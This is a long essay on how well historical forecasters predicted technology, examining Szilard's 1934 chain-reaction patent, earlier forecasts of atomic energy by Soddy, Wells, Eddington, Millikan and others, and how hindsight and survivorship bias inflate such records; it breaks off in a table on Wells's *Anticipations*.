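A complete list of forecasts would remove survivorship bias but not hindsight bias, because readers would still know which forecasts came true. Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in the experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

Israeli students read passages of about 150 words on real but obscure events. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage had four possible outcomes, and the students estimated the probability of each. One group did not learn what had happened. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one outcome as true, a different one for each group, so most of these students read something false.

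Students who had read that the British won gave that outcome an average probability of 57.2 percent, compared with 33.8 percent among students who had not learned the outcome. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won, which did not happen, gave a Gurkha victory 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those not told the outcome. Across all the passages and groups, students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

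The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 if they did not know the outcome, 5.78 if they believed the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had won.

Fischhoff acknowledged that some of this could be sensible learning, since someone who finds out that the Gurkhas won has a reason to think that such campaigns favour them. In his second experiment, he asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Readers who ask whether Fermi should have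 given Szilard's idea more than 10 percent are in much the same position as the students in the third experiment.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, in which Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures. In one, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other may come from the same data, since it also covers depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's original design is therefore uncertain, but evidence for the bias itself extends well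 beyond that design. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers on it, in settings from medical diagnosis to business start-ups.

Hindsight bias can distort how someone judges a single forecast, even one that nobody selected for its success. A colleague who watched Szilard file his patent in 1934, and followed the idea until it succeeded, could later exaggerate how promising it had looked. Survivorship bias can mislead even someone who judges each forecast fairly. A reader could see how uncertain Szilard's argument was in 1933 and still wrongly treat his success as typical.

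The two errors can also reinforce each other. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to those they believed had not. A forecaster who makes this mistake in a memoir presents a doubtful guess that came true as a confident forecast, which readers are more likely to remember. A good story, such as Szilard at the traffic lights, makes the mistake worse, since Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the stronger the hindsight bias.

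*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, reports that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. A stricter remedy is to mix a successful proposal with others from the same period and ask experts to rate them all without knowing which ones worked. It is too late to do this with physicists for Szilard's proposal, because they all know that the chain reaction worked.

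## How much did Szilard himself get right?

Szilard's patent papers and letters from 1934 survive, so readers can see what he proposed before anyone knew that the chain reaction worked. He got much less right than people usually credit him with, but what he got right was important.

In her study for MIRI, Grace checked the popular story and looked for lessons that might apply to AI. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews. MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions.

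She rated Szilard's predictions higher than his actions. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His later campaign to stop physicists publishing probably slowed the German bomb project, but the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The letter that he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee, which does not seem to have caused the later surge of American work on the bomb.

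Grace counted Szilard's predictions of the chain reaction and the powerful bomb as successes, and also his prediction that such bombs could play a critical role in the war with Germany. The last judgment is generous, because Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test, and Szilard was right only in the sense that it could have happened.

### The patent

In April 2014, Grace interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology. According to *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Szilard patented a conditional idea rather than a fission bomb or reactor: if some nuclear process starts with one neutron and produces more than one, it could drive a chain reaction that releases a lot of energy. Nobody in 1934 had observed such a process. Physicists expected a neutron to add or remove a particle or two, not to break a nucleus in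 half. Szilard had in mind something like artificial radioactivity, which Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie had just discovered. A neutron would make an atom radioactive, and the atom would then give off another neutron or two.

On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein goes through the patent in detail. Szilard's main example was a cycle of two reactions:

1. A carbon-12 nucleus absorbs a "double neutron", meaning two neutrons stuck together. It becomes carbon-13 and releases a single neutron.
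2. A beryllium-9 nucleus absorbs the single neutron. It becomes beryllium-8 and releases a double neutron, which can start the cycle again.

Two neutrons do not form a stable particle, so the reaction would not work. Even if they did, each cycle would begin and end with one double neutron, so the reaction would never grow. Wellerstein calculates that a cycle would release 3.3 million electronvolts, compared with about 200 million from splitting a uranium nucleus. Szilard also relied on a particle made of four neutrons, and he wrote that a chain needed two kinds of neutron, although a fission chain needs only the ordinary kind.

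Szilard suggested another chain reaction, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two. But each reaction uses up about 1.7 million electronvolts, so the two new neutrons have less energy between them than the one absorbed, and the chain soon dies out.

Szilard had a better reason for choosing beryllium than this suggests. According to the atomic masses physicists accepted in 1934, a beryllium nucleus was slightly heavier than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into, so breaking it up should have released energy. In a draft of his specification, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, he argued from the published mass that something must be holding beryllium together, and that a collision with a neutron might overcome it. Teller, in a Web of Stories interview, called beryllium "the obvious donor of neutrons".

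The accepted masses were wrong. Szilard later recalled in *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard* that he and six co-authors fired X-rays at beryllium in 1934 and found that freeing a neutron took between about 1.5 and 2 million electronvolts. Their result helped persuade the physicist Hans Bethe to revise the mass of helium, which explained why beryllium is stable. Beryllium, Szilard's favourite candidate, therefore failed partly because of other people's measurement errors, which he helped to correct.

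Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard wanted to start with iridium, element 77. This looks like a slip for indium, element 49, but Szilard didn't start with indium either. The biologist Max Perutz wrote in a 1993 review of a Szilard biography for The New York Review of Books that Szilard bombarded beryllium first and indium later, and Szilard gave the same order in his own summary of his career. The correction strengthens Wellerstein's point that Szilard began at the wrong end of the periodic table, because beryllium is element 4 and uranium is element 92.

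People who cite Szilard as a model of foresight rarely mention that he abandoned his own forecast just before it came true. He had been studying indium, which has only two natural isotopes but showed three different half-lives after he bombarded it with neutrons, and he wondered whether the neutrons were splitting it. In 1938 he found that one of the half-lives came from an ordinary indium nucleus in an excited state, and he gave up. On 21 December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann found their evidence of fission that same month, and when Szilard heard about it in January he asked the Admiralty to keep the patent after all.

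### Uranium

In a patent application of March 1934, Szilard gave uranium and thorium as examples of "metastable" elements, heavy enough to release energy by breaking up, and said that chains of ordinary neutrons were possible only with such an element. The passage is missing from the final patent. Gene Dannen, who researches Szilard's life and debated Wellerstein in the comments on Restricted Data, credits Szilard with naming the right element. Wellerstein calls it a coincidence. Szilard considered uranium metastable because it emits alpha particles, but alpha emission does not show that a neutron will split it.

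Wellerstein has the stronger case. Szilard chose thorium for the same reason, and natural thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Szilard also never bombarded uranium to see whether it gave off neutrons, although Dannen believes he would have discovered them if he had. Dannen thinks Szilard's real mistake was trusting Fermi and other good physicists, who thought they were using neutrons to turn uranium into heavier elements when they were actually splitting it.

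### Were his colleagues right to doubt him?

Wellerstein described Szilard to Grace as "half-crank and half-visionary". He sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work, since no experiment supported it. He thinks the patent looks visionary only to readers who filter out the wrong and confused parts, which they can do only because they know about fission. Keeping only the parts that turned out to be right is survivorship bias within a single document.

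Dannen objects that Szilard's fellow physicists had not read his patent applications, so the errors in the applications cannot explain their doubts. He thinks they doubted Szilard because they believed atomic energy was impossible. He also points out that Rutherford had suggested double neutrons in 1920, and that a sensible inventor drafts a patent broadly to stop rivals getting round it. These points make Szilard look less like a crank and suggest that some physicists doubted him for poor reasons, but they do not show that a physicist who had read the applications carefully would have been wrong to doubt him.

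The British patent examiner had to read Szilard's patent applications closely. The patent draughtsman W. J. Bowstead forwarded the examiner's questions about several of them and warned that there was more to fix before refiling (Bowstead, 1935). The examiner had never heard of "triplogen", did not understand "neutrino", and could not follow Szilard's account of how thick the material had to be.

Companies were not convinced either. On 17 March 1934, Szilard sent a letter and an H. G. Wells novel about atomic energy to Sir Hugo Hirst, chairman of Britain's General Electric Company. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but he had reason to believe that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'. He accepted that physicists had conclusive arguments that nobody could create new sources of energy at present, but he was "not so sure whether they do not miss the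 point". The letter is better evidence of his confidence than anything he recalled after Hiroshima. It shows that he thought the experts might be wrong, which is a more modest claim than predicting that atomic power would arrive.

That summer the company turned down a different invention of his, a way to use neutrons to make radioactive substitutes for radium in medicine. Its research director estimated that the process would yield at most one useful particle for every 10¹³ fired. Szilard replied that this was too low by a factor of at least ten million. In October the company admitted that it had been wrong about who discovered the underlying effect, but did not change its decision. Doctors now routinely use radioactive materials that reactors produce with neutrons, so Szilard was right about the idea's promise. But he was badly wrong about the details of another nuclear invention, and the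 company had no easy way to tell which of the two he was right about.

### What he got right

The best defence of Szilard is that his conditional claim was correct and did not depend on beryllium or double neutrons. He also took it further than the popular story suggests. In the draft specification he imagined a hollow sphere of reacting material with a source of neutrons inside. Collisions inside the material produce new neutrons, while others escape through the surface, so a thin layer loses too many to keep the reaction going. He worked out how thick it had to be from two quantities:

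- *a*, the average distance a neutron travels between collisions
- *f*, the average number of collisions it takes to produce one new neutron

In Szilard's equations, the critical thickness is roughly proportional to *a*√*f*, so if a material needs four times as many collisions to produce a new neutron, the layer has to be about twice as thick. In a layer thicker than the critical value, he wrote, "we can produce an explosion". The argument works for any process that multiplies neutrons, so it remained valid even though his examples failed.

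Dannen takes this sentence as proof that Szilard had conceived a nuclear weapon. Wellerstein doubts that Szilard had strong grounds for the idea. A bomb has to release its energy before the material blows itself apart, and the slow radioactive decays Szilard had in mind would probably have taken too long. Szilard had identified one condition for a bomb, but that is far less than the "patent application for the atomic bomb" that the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, credits him with.

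Even the conditional needs qualifying. At the traffic lights, Szilard thought that two new neutrons for each one absorbed would be enough to sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium emits more than two neutrons each time it splits, but no lump of it, however large, will sustain a reaction by itself, because most of its atoms absorb too many neutrons without splitting. A sustained reaction depends on how many of the new neutrons cause another split. The first reactor therefore needed very pure graphite to slow the neutrons down, and bomb-makers needed plutonium or had to separate out the rare form of uranium that splits easily.

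Wellerstein agrees that Szilard was better prepared than anyone to see what fission meant. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and could quickly tell which of his ideas to keep. His failed work on beryllium also helped. In 1934 he and his colleague T. A. Chalmers had discovered that gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn used this to bombard uranium with slow neutrons, so they could recognise the fast neutrons that came from fission. They found about two for each nucleus that split.

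Szilard's head start on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction was short. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week of one another once they knew about fission. Before that, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it. Ord concludes that the idea was very easy to discover for anyone who knew about fission. Fission was harder to discover, and Szilard did not foresee it.

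Szilard's forecast of July 1939 deserves more attention than the one at the traffic lights. He concluded that lumps of uranium embedded in graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction, and he derived an approximate formula for the arrangement. He sent a paper on it to the *Physical Review* in February 1940, but the government asked the journal not to publish it. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago ran a reactor based on this design. The forecast named the right materials and the right process, and Szilard wrote it down well before the result. But it came after the discovery of fission and looked only about three years ahead. It also followed a mistake. In the spring of 1939 he and Fermi had believed that uranium and water would work, until another physicist, George Placzek, explained why they would not.

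### His other forecasts

Perutz wrote that Szilard "invariably foresaw the worst, and was often proved right". Someone who always expects disaster will be right whenever disaster comes, so his false alarms matter as much as his successes. These are some of his better-known forecasts, most of them from Perutz's review:

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1933 | Hitler would soon overrun all of Europe, so his family should leave Budapest | Germany controlled most of the continent by 1942 |
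| 1934 | Suddenly heating light elements such as heavy hydrogen would release nuclear energy | Hydrogen bombs do this, with a fission bomb supplying the heat |
| 1938 | Scientists who moved to America could hope for 10 or 15 years of undisturbed work | The United States entered the war in 1941, and many of them joined the war effort |
| March 1945 | Using the atomic bomb would start an arms race with the Soviet Union | There was an arms race, though the Soviet project had already begun |
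| 1945 | Rockets might one day carry atomic bombs to American cities | Both superpowers had such rockets by about 1960 |
| January 1962 | The chances of getting through the next ten years without war were slim | There was no such war |

The last of these is his clearest miss. In *Are We on the Road to War?*, a speech he gave on several campuses, Szilard (1962) said he believed the country was heading for all-out war. He acted on this belief during the Cuban missile crisis that October, when he packed fifteen pieces of luggage and flew to Geneva, where he introduced himself as "the first refugee from the third world war". If "slim" meant a 10 percent chance of avoiding war, he gave a 90 percent chance to a war that did not happen. This miss belongs in his track record alongside the success, though it does not prove that his estimate was unreasonable, especially since the crisis came close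 to war.

The table cannot give a hit rate, because it lists forecasts that a biographer and a reviewer found worth retelling. It also mixes different kinds of forecast. Szilard's warnings about Hitler and the arms race were political judgements that others shared. Wellerstein calls Szilard truly visionary about the arms race, but says the same of the physicist Niels Bohr and of Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science. Only the forecast about light elements is an a priori technology forecast like the chain reaction. It was a good one, although Wellerstein doubts that Szilard recognised fusion as different from the other reactions he was proposing.

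### What should count as the hit?

In 1934, Szilard argued that a chain reaction would be possible if some process multiplied neutrons, and he hoped that such a process existed. His argument was sound, but he had only a list of candidates for the process. He favoured one that did not work, and he had listed the one that did for the wrong reason.

A reader in 1934 who was 90 percent sure of the first claim, but thought there was only a 5 percent chance that the process existed in nature, should have given the whole forecast a 4.5 percent chance of being right. The neutron counts of 1939 raised the second probability but did not change the first.

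In 1934 Szilard correctly predicted that if neutrons could be made to multiply, a large enough assembly would release nuclear energy, possibly as an explosion. He was also right about the graphite reactor in 1939, but that was a separate prediction, made over a shorter period and with much better evidence. He did not predict fission or give a date for the bomb in either case. He was still cautious about the bomb in 1939, when he and Einstein wrote in the letter to Roosevelt that powerful bombs were "conceivable—though much less certain" than a chain reaction.

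## Who else forecast atomic energy before fission?

By the time Szilard had his idea in 1933, people had been predicting atomic energy for thirty years. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, collected what scientists, writers and journalists said about it before 1939. Thirteen of the scientists they discuss had won Nobel Prizes or later did. Nearly everyone agreed that atoms hold an enormous amount of energy, but they disagreed about whether anyone could release it. Most of the optimists had the wrong process in mind or none at all.

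### Faster radioactive decay

Radium prompted the first forecasts. In 1903 Pierre Curie and his assistant found that it constantly gives off enough heat to stay warmer than its surroundings. Newspapers soon announced that an ounce could drive a car around the world.

Frederick Soddy, a British chemist, had just discovered with Rutherford that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements. Soddy (1909), in *The Interpretation of Radium*, made the case for atomic energy in three steps:

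1. A bottle holding about a pound of uranium oxide, worth about £1, contains the energy of some 900 tons of coal, but the uranium takes a thousand million years or more to give it out.
2. Radium is chemically an ordinary element, much like barium, so other elements probably hold similar energy and simply do not release it.
3. Anyone who learned to break up atoms at will could use this energy, though scientists had "no hint of how even to begin the quest".

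Soddy's figure for uranium was good, but partly by luck. It is about three times too high for radioactive decay by modern values. But fission, which he knew nothing about, releases about four times as much energy per atom as the whole series of decays from uranium to lead, so 900 tons is close to what a reactor could in principle get from his bottle. The second step was wrong, because most common elements do not release energy when they break apart.

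Others suggested ways to take the third step. In 1911 the chemist William Ramsay imagined a catalyst that would speed up radioactive decay. H. G. Wells used the same idea in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which a scientist sets off artificial radioactivity in 1933 and countries fight an atomic war in the 1950s. His bombs work by making decay explosively fast, as a reviewer explained in Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914). Wells was not an independent forecaster, because the novel's dedication, quoted by Strub in *Soddy, Wells und die Atombombe*, acknowledges that long passages come from Soddy's eleventh chapter. In a 1921 book, the German chemist Walther Nernst discussed uranium as an explosive and compared the Earth to an island of guncotton that nobody had yet found a match to light.

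In 1905 Gustave Le Bon, a French writer best known for his book on crowds, argued that all matter gives off "intra-atomic energy" as it slowly dissolves into the ether, the substance that physicists then thought filled space. He was right that ordinary matter holds vast energy, but for the wrong reasons. He had earlier announced a new kind of radiation, "black light", which does not exist.

None of these schemes would have worked. Rutherford told an American audience in 1914 that every attempt to change the rate of radioactive decay had failed, and nobody has since found a way to speed up uranium's decay enough to be useful. Fission is a different process, in which a neutron splits the nucleus.

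### The exploding planet

Many early forecasts were about the end of the world. In 1903 Soddy called the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a suitable detonator. Rutherford joked about a wave of disintegration that would turn the whole planet into helium. A colleague published the joke, and people came to associate Rutherford with the idea that "some fool in a laboratory" might blow up the universe. Aston, the Cambridge physicist who weighed atoms, mentioned in 1922 that an experiment might turn the Earth into a new star, though he thought the chance too remote to take seriously.

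The historian Spencer Weart argues in *Images of nuclear energy*, a 1991 summary of his book *Nuclear Fear*, that these images came from an old myth rather than from physics. People had long linked the transmutation of metals with destruction and rebirth, and they applied the same story to radium as soon as they heard that its atoms change. If Weart is right, someone who imagined atomic doom in 1905 was repeating a myth that happened to resemble what later occurred at Hiroshima. People who feared that the whole planet would explode were wrong.

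Rutherford answered them well, telling a friend that if such an explosion were possible, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. But in 1939 Otto Frisch, who had just helped explain fission, reasoned similarly and wrongly concluded that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, since deposits of it survive in the ground. He overlooked what engineers could do with purified uranium and graphite.

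### Turning hydrogen into helium

In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed a different source of energy, the conversion of hydrogen into helium. Aston had found that a helium atom weighs about 0.7 percent less than four hydrogen atoms. According to Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², the missing mass must come out as energy. Eddington calculated that a star would have all the heat it needed if hydrogen made up 5 percent of its mass. He wondered whether people would learn to release this energy, and whether they would use it for their well-being or for suicide.

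This was an excellent forecast, and the Sun does run on hydrogen turning into helium. But Kragh (2021), in *Reluctant Pioneer of Nuclear Astrophysics*, finds that Eddington was never committed to this theory. He had earlier suggested that protons and electrons in stars annihilate each other, which they do not, and by the late 1920s he leaned towards that idea again. He worried, among other things, that forming helium would require four protons and two electrons to meet in one place. People who quote only the 1920 address are using hindsight to choose the better of his two theories.

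Aston told the British Association in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. Politicians then took up the idea. In *The World in 2030* (1930), the former Lord Chancellor Birkenhead predicted that physicists would find a way to release this energy before 2030. Winston Churchill made a very similar forecast in *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), and added that the new explosive forces could annihilate whole nations. Both men wrote that scientists lacked only the match for the bonfire, that 50,000 tons of water could shift Ireland into the Atlantic, and that a 600-horsepower engine could run for a thousand hours on a tank the size of a fountain pen. Unless they came up with these details independently, the two forecasts count as one.

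Some chemists thought they had already transmuted elements. Ramsay reported in 1907 that radium had turned copper into lithium. In 1924 the German chemist Adolf Miethe announced that he had made gold from mercury, and in 1927 the Swedish chemist John Tandberg announced that he had made helium from hydrogen at room temperature. All three claims were wrong, and few people remember them now. But a reader in the 1920s deciding how far to trust news of atomic energy would have had to take such claims into account.

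Other forecasters said little about how anyone would release the energy. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably control it, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century. The same year, newspapers quoted an unnamed Oxford scientist who expected success within "five, ten, or at the outside twenty years". The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought in 1924 that atomic energy would come after people had travelled to the Moon. The Czech writer Karel Čapek published a satire in 1922 about a machine that gets energy by destroying matter completely, and a novel in 1924 about an atomic explosive. The satire opens on New Year's Day 1943, a month after Fermi's team ran the first reactor.

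The table lists the main forecasts and two made after the discovery of the neutron in 1932. "Hinted" means the forecaster mentioned explosions or self-destruction without describing a weapon.

| Forecaster | Source of the energy | When | Weapon? | What proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soddy, 1903–15 | Breaking up uranium, and probably other elements, at will | No date | Yes | The amount of energy in uranium |
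| Ramsay, 1911 | A catalyst for radioactive decay | No date | Hinted | The size of the store of energy |
| Wells, 1914 | Explosively fast decay | 1950s | Yes | Atomic bombs, about ten years sooner than he expected |
| Eddington, 1920 | Hydrogen turning into helium | No date | Hinted | The source of the Sun's energy |
| Nernst, 1921 | Decay of uranium | No date | Hinted | Uranium as an explosive |
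| Aston, 1922 | Hydrogen turning into helium | No date | Hinted | The energy released when hydrogen fuses |
| Vernadsky, 1922 | Not stated | Soon, or in a century | Hinted | Control of atomic energy |
| Oxford scientist, 1922 | Breaking up uranium and thorium | Within 20 years | Yes | Uranium, the bomb and roughly the date |
| Čapek, 1922–24 | Complete destruction of matter | 1943 | Yes | The bomb and the date |
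| Haldane, 1924 | Not stated | After travel to the Moon | Yes | The bomb, but it came first |
| Birkenhead, 1930, and Churchill, 1931 | Hydrogen turning into helium | Before 2030; within 50 years | Yes | Hydrogen bombs, which fuse heavy hydrogen |
| Landau, 1934 | A neutron reaction that releases more neutrons | No date | No | The process |
| Frédéric Joliot-Curie, 1935 | Explosive chains of transmutations | No date | Hinted | The idea of a chain |

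### Millikan's argument

Robert Millikan, who had won a Nobel Prize for measuring the charge of the electron, thought that most of this was nonsense. He was annoyed by talk of scientists blowing up the globe, and blamed Soddy for starting it. In September 1928 he gave chemists in New York a detailed argument that people would never get much energy from atoms. Millikan (1928), in *Available Energy*, reasoned as follows:

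1. A change in atoms gives off energy only if the products weigh less than the atoms did before.
2. Aston's measurements show that no element with an atomic weight below about 100 can give off energy by ejecting an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. These elements make up more than 99 percent of all matter.
3. Radioactive elements can give off energy, but they are too scarce to matter.
4. Building heavier atoms out of hydrogen would provide practically unlimited energy.
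5. Cosmic rays, the penetrating radiation that reaches the Earth from space, come from atoms forming in this way.
6. Cosmic rays are as strong at midnight as at noon, so they do not come from the Sun. Atoms must therefore form in the extreme cold of the space between the stars.
7. Nobody can reproduce those conditions on Earth, so people will still depend on the Sun in a billion years.

The first two steps were right, and they refuted Soddy's claim that ordinary elements hold energy that breaking them up could release. The same reasoning showed that a planet could not explode, at least not in that way. The fourth step was also right, and Eddington had already made the same point.

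The third step is a mistake that a reader could have caught by doing a simple calculation from Soddy's book. Soddy believed that the mines of Cornwall had produced more than ten tons of uranium in the previous year. At 900 tons of coal for each bottle, that uranium held as much energy as more than 20 million tons of coal, and it was a minor product of one English county. Millikan thought that radioactive elements might keep a few peanut and popcorn sellers in business. Uranium was scarce compared with iron, but it was plentiful enough for such a concentrated fuel. The obstacle was that nobody knew how to make it release its energy quickly.

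Millikan also considered only one way a heavy atom could break up, by throwing off an alpha particle. Badash and colleagues point out that physicists could see from the mass measurements he relied on that splitting a heavy nucleus into two medium-sized ones would release energy. But none of them expected a nucleus to lose such large pieces, because in decades of experiments they had seen only small particles come off.

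The fifth step was the most impressive and the most mistaken. Millikan and his colleague G. H. Cameron had measured how quickly cosmic rays weaken as they pass through water, and had sorted the rays into three groups. They then calculated how quickly radiation from newly formed helium, oxygen and silicon should weaken:

| Element forming | Predicted absorption per metre of water | Measured absorption per metre of water |
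|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Oxygen | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Silicon | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Millikan said this left him and Cameron with "no doubt whatever" that they were detecting the "birth-cries" of atoms. But the rays from space are mostly fast protons and other nuclei, and have nothing to do with atoms forming. Millikan had considered whether electric fields might produce the rays, but ruled this out partly because it would take the equivalent of 216 million volts. Natural processes in space accelerate particles to far higher energies than that.

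Because the fifth step fails, the sixth has no support. Hydrogen turns into helium in the hot centres of stars, so in Millikan's seventh step people rely for a billion years on the process he said did not happen in the Sun. Physicists have also fused hydrogen on Earth, including in the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb in 1952, a year before Millikan died.

His reasoning was careful, quantitative and based on the latest measurements, and much of it was correct. But after showing that certain processes could not supply energy, he wrongly concluded that no process could. That conclusion required a complete list of the ways to get energy from a nucleus, which nobody had in 1928.

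### What could a careful reader have known in 1930?

A reader who compared these forecasts in 1930 could have rejected some of them for good reasons. Le Bon's ether explained nothing. Ramsay's and Wells's forecasts depended on a way to speed up radioactive decay, which experimenters had repeatedly failed to find. Aston's measurements ruled out getting energy by breaking up common elements. Eddington and Aston were clearly right that fusing hydrogen would release energy, but neither could say how to do it.

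The same reader had reasons to doubt Millikan's account of cosmic rays. In 1929 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Werner Kolhörster found signs that the rays included charged particles able to pass through several centimetres of gold, whereas Millikan's calculation assumed the rays were a form of light. That year Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans used the new quantum mechanics to argue that nuclei could combine inside stars at about 40 million degrees. According to *Before Bethe* (Kragh, 2022), other scientists had cited their paper only six times by the end of 1931, so most readers would have missed it.

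Nobody could have told from the published arguments whether someone would soon discover a new way to release atomic energy. When Frisch explained fission to Niels Bohr in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" If Bohr had not foreseen fission, a careful outsider had little chance of doing so. A reader in 1930 could sensibly have concluded that the energy existed, that no known method could release a useful amount of it, and that a new method might or might not turn up. That reader would not have expected an atomic bomb by 1945, but should not have called one impossible.

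Judging the arguments well could therefore mislead a reader. Millikan's physics was a better argument than Wells's fiction, but Wells gave a more accurate idea of what would happen over the next fifteen years.

### After the neutron

Forecasters could be more specific after James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. When someone asked Landau in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said that it seemed to be for reactions set off by charged particles. But if anyone found a reaction that was set off by neutrons and released more of them, he added, "one is all set". This is essentially the conditional claim in Szilard's patent, but Landau made it in conversation and apparently did not pursue it.

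John Dunning may have been a third person with the idea. On 26 January 1939, the day after he detected fission in New York, he wrote in his notebook that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "since 1932–35". He already knew about fission by then, so the note is weaker evidence than a document from 1934. Still, Szilard's patent shows only that he wrote the idea down, and other people may have had it without leaving a record.

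Rutherford was less dismissive than the "moonshine" story suggests. Around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons had opened new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity without using much energy. He did not suggest a chain reaction, which would do this.

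Other experts became more pessimistic in the years before the first reactor ran in December 1942. Einstein called the effort fruitless in December 1934. Eddington, who had been hopeful in 1920, wrote in 1935 that practical atomic energy was no more than a dream for idle moments. Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions.

Some optimists were no better informed than the skeptics. After Rutherford's speech in 1933, the Associated Press asked American scientists whether they agreed with him. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators, said that getting energy out was "purely a matter of marksmanship", meaning that a larger share of his particles had to hit their targets. No accelerator has become a practical power source that way. The chemist Samuel Lind and Isidor Rabi, who later took the idea of a chain reaction to Fermi, sided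 with Rutherford. They were right about Lawrence's method, even though he correctly predicted that atomic energy was coming.

### How many of them were right?

The number of hits among the thirteen entries in the table of forecasters depends on what a forecaster had to get right:

| What counts as a hit | Hits out of 13 |
|---|---|
| People might release useful energy from atoms | 13 |
| They would also make a weapon | 6 |
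| A process that people later used, either hydrogen fusion or a neutron chain reaction | 4 |
| The neutron chain reaction used in the first reactor and the first bombs | 1 |
| A date within about 15 years of the first reactor | 3 |
| Both the process and the date | 0 |

A generous judge could raise some of these scores. Soddy, Nernst and the Oxford scientist all expected people to get energy by making uranium atoms break up, which loosely describes fission. Churchill would be right about both the process and the date if hydrogen bombs count, since they arrived within his fifty years. Of the three forecasters with good dates, one was writing satire, one was writing a novel based on a mistaken theory, and one was relying on quantum theory to provide a method he could not describe.

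In 1934 Szilard had a far more exact idea of the process than Soddy or Churchill did, and unlike Landau he developed his idea and looked for an element that would work. The other forecasters were right about atomic energy in general, but that does not show that many of them could have written his patent.

The thirteen hits in the first row are also not independent. Wells borrowed from Soddy, Eddington used Aston's measurements, and most of the forecasts, like Szilard's, depended on some nucleus giving off enough neutrons. In an estimate of how often people foresee technologies, atomic energy is therefore closer to one hit than to thirteen.

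The list is also selected on the outcome, since it was only after atomic energy came to matter that historians looked for people who had written about it. The search had begun by 31 August 1945, three weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, when The Spectator printed a prewar poem, *The Atom* (Thornely, 1945), saying it deserved "a high place among predictions of atomic warfare".

A wider reference class would contain many more misses, because people who expected great things from radioactivity also predicted much besides power and bombs. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. Soddy wrote that people who could transmute matter would thaw the poles and turn deserts into gardens. Newspapers reported that radium might cure all cancer and make the blind see. Weart counts about a hundred patent medicines containing radium on sale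 by 1930, for complaints from warts to baldness.

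## How good are the full records of celebrated forecasters?

The celebrated forecaster H. G. Wells first published *Anticipations*, a book of serious forecasts, in 1901, thirteen years before his novel about atomic bombs. In it, Wells (1902) gave up storytelling because fiction "permits of no open alternatives". He tried to work out from the causes he could see how people would travel, live and fight in the twentieth century.

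H. G. Wells made one of his best forecasts by rejecting an earlier one of his own. London's population had grown sevenfold in a century, so he had once assumed that it would do so again, and had imagined huge tenements above roofed streets. In *Anticipations* he argued that the size of a city is limited by the daily journey to work, which he thought would never take much more than an hour each way. People on foot can live about four miles from the centre, and people with horses seven or eight. A cheap service at 30 miles an hour extends the limit to 30 miles, which gives an area of more than 2,800 square miles. He concluded that cities would spread outward instead of upward, and that by 2000 a Londoner might live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. Many people who work in London now live that far away.

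His other forecasts varied a good deal:

| Forecast in *Anticipations* | What happened |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles will get their own wide roads, with separate lanes for each direction and bridges where routes cross | Right, but he expected thousands of miles of them abroad by 1910, and Italy opened its first motorway in 1924 |
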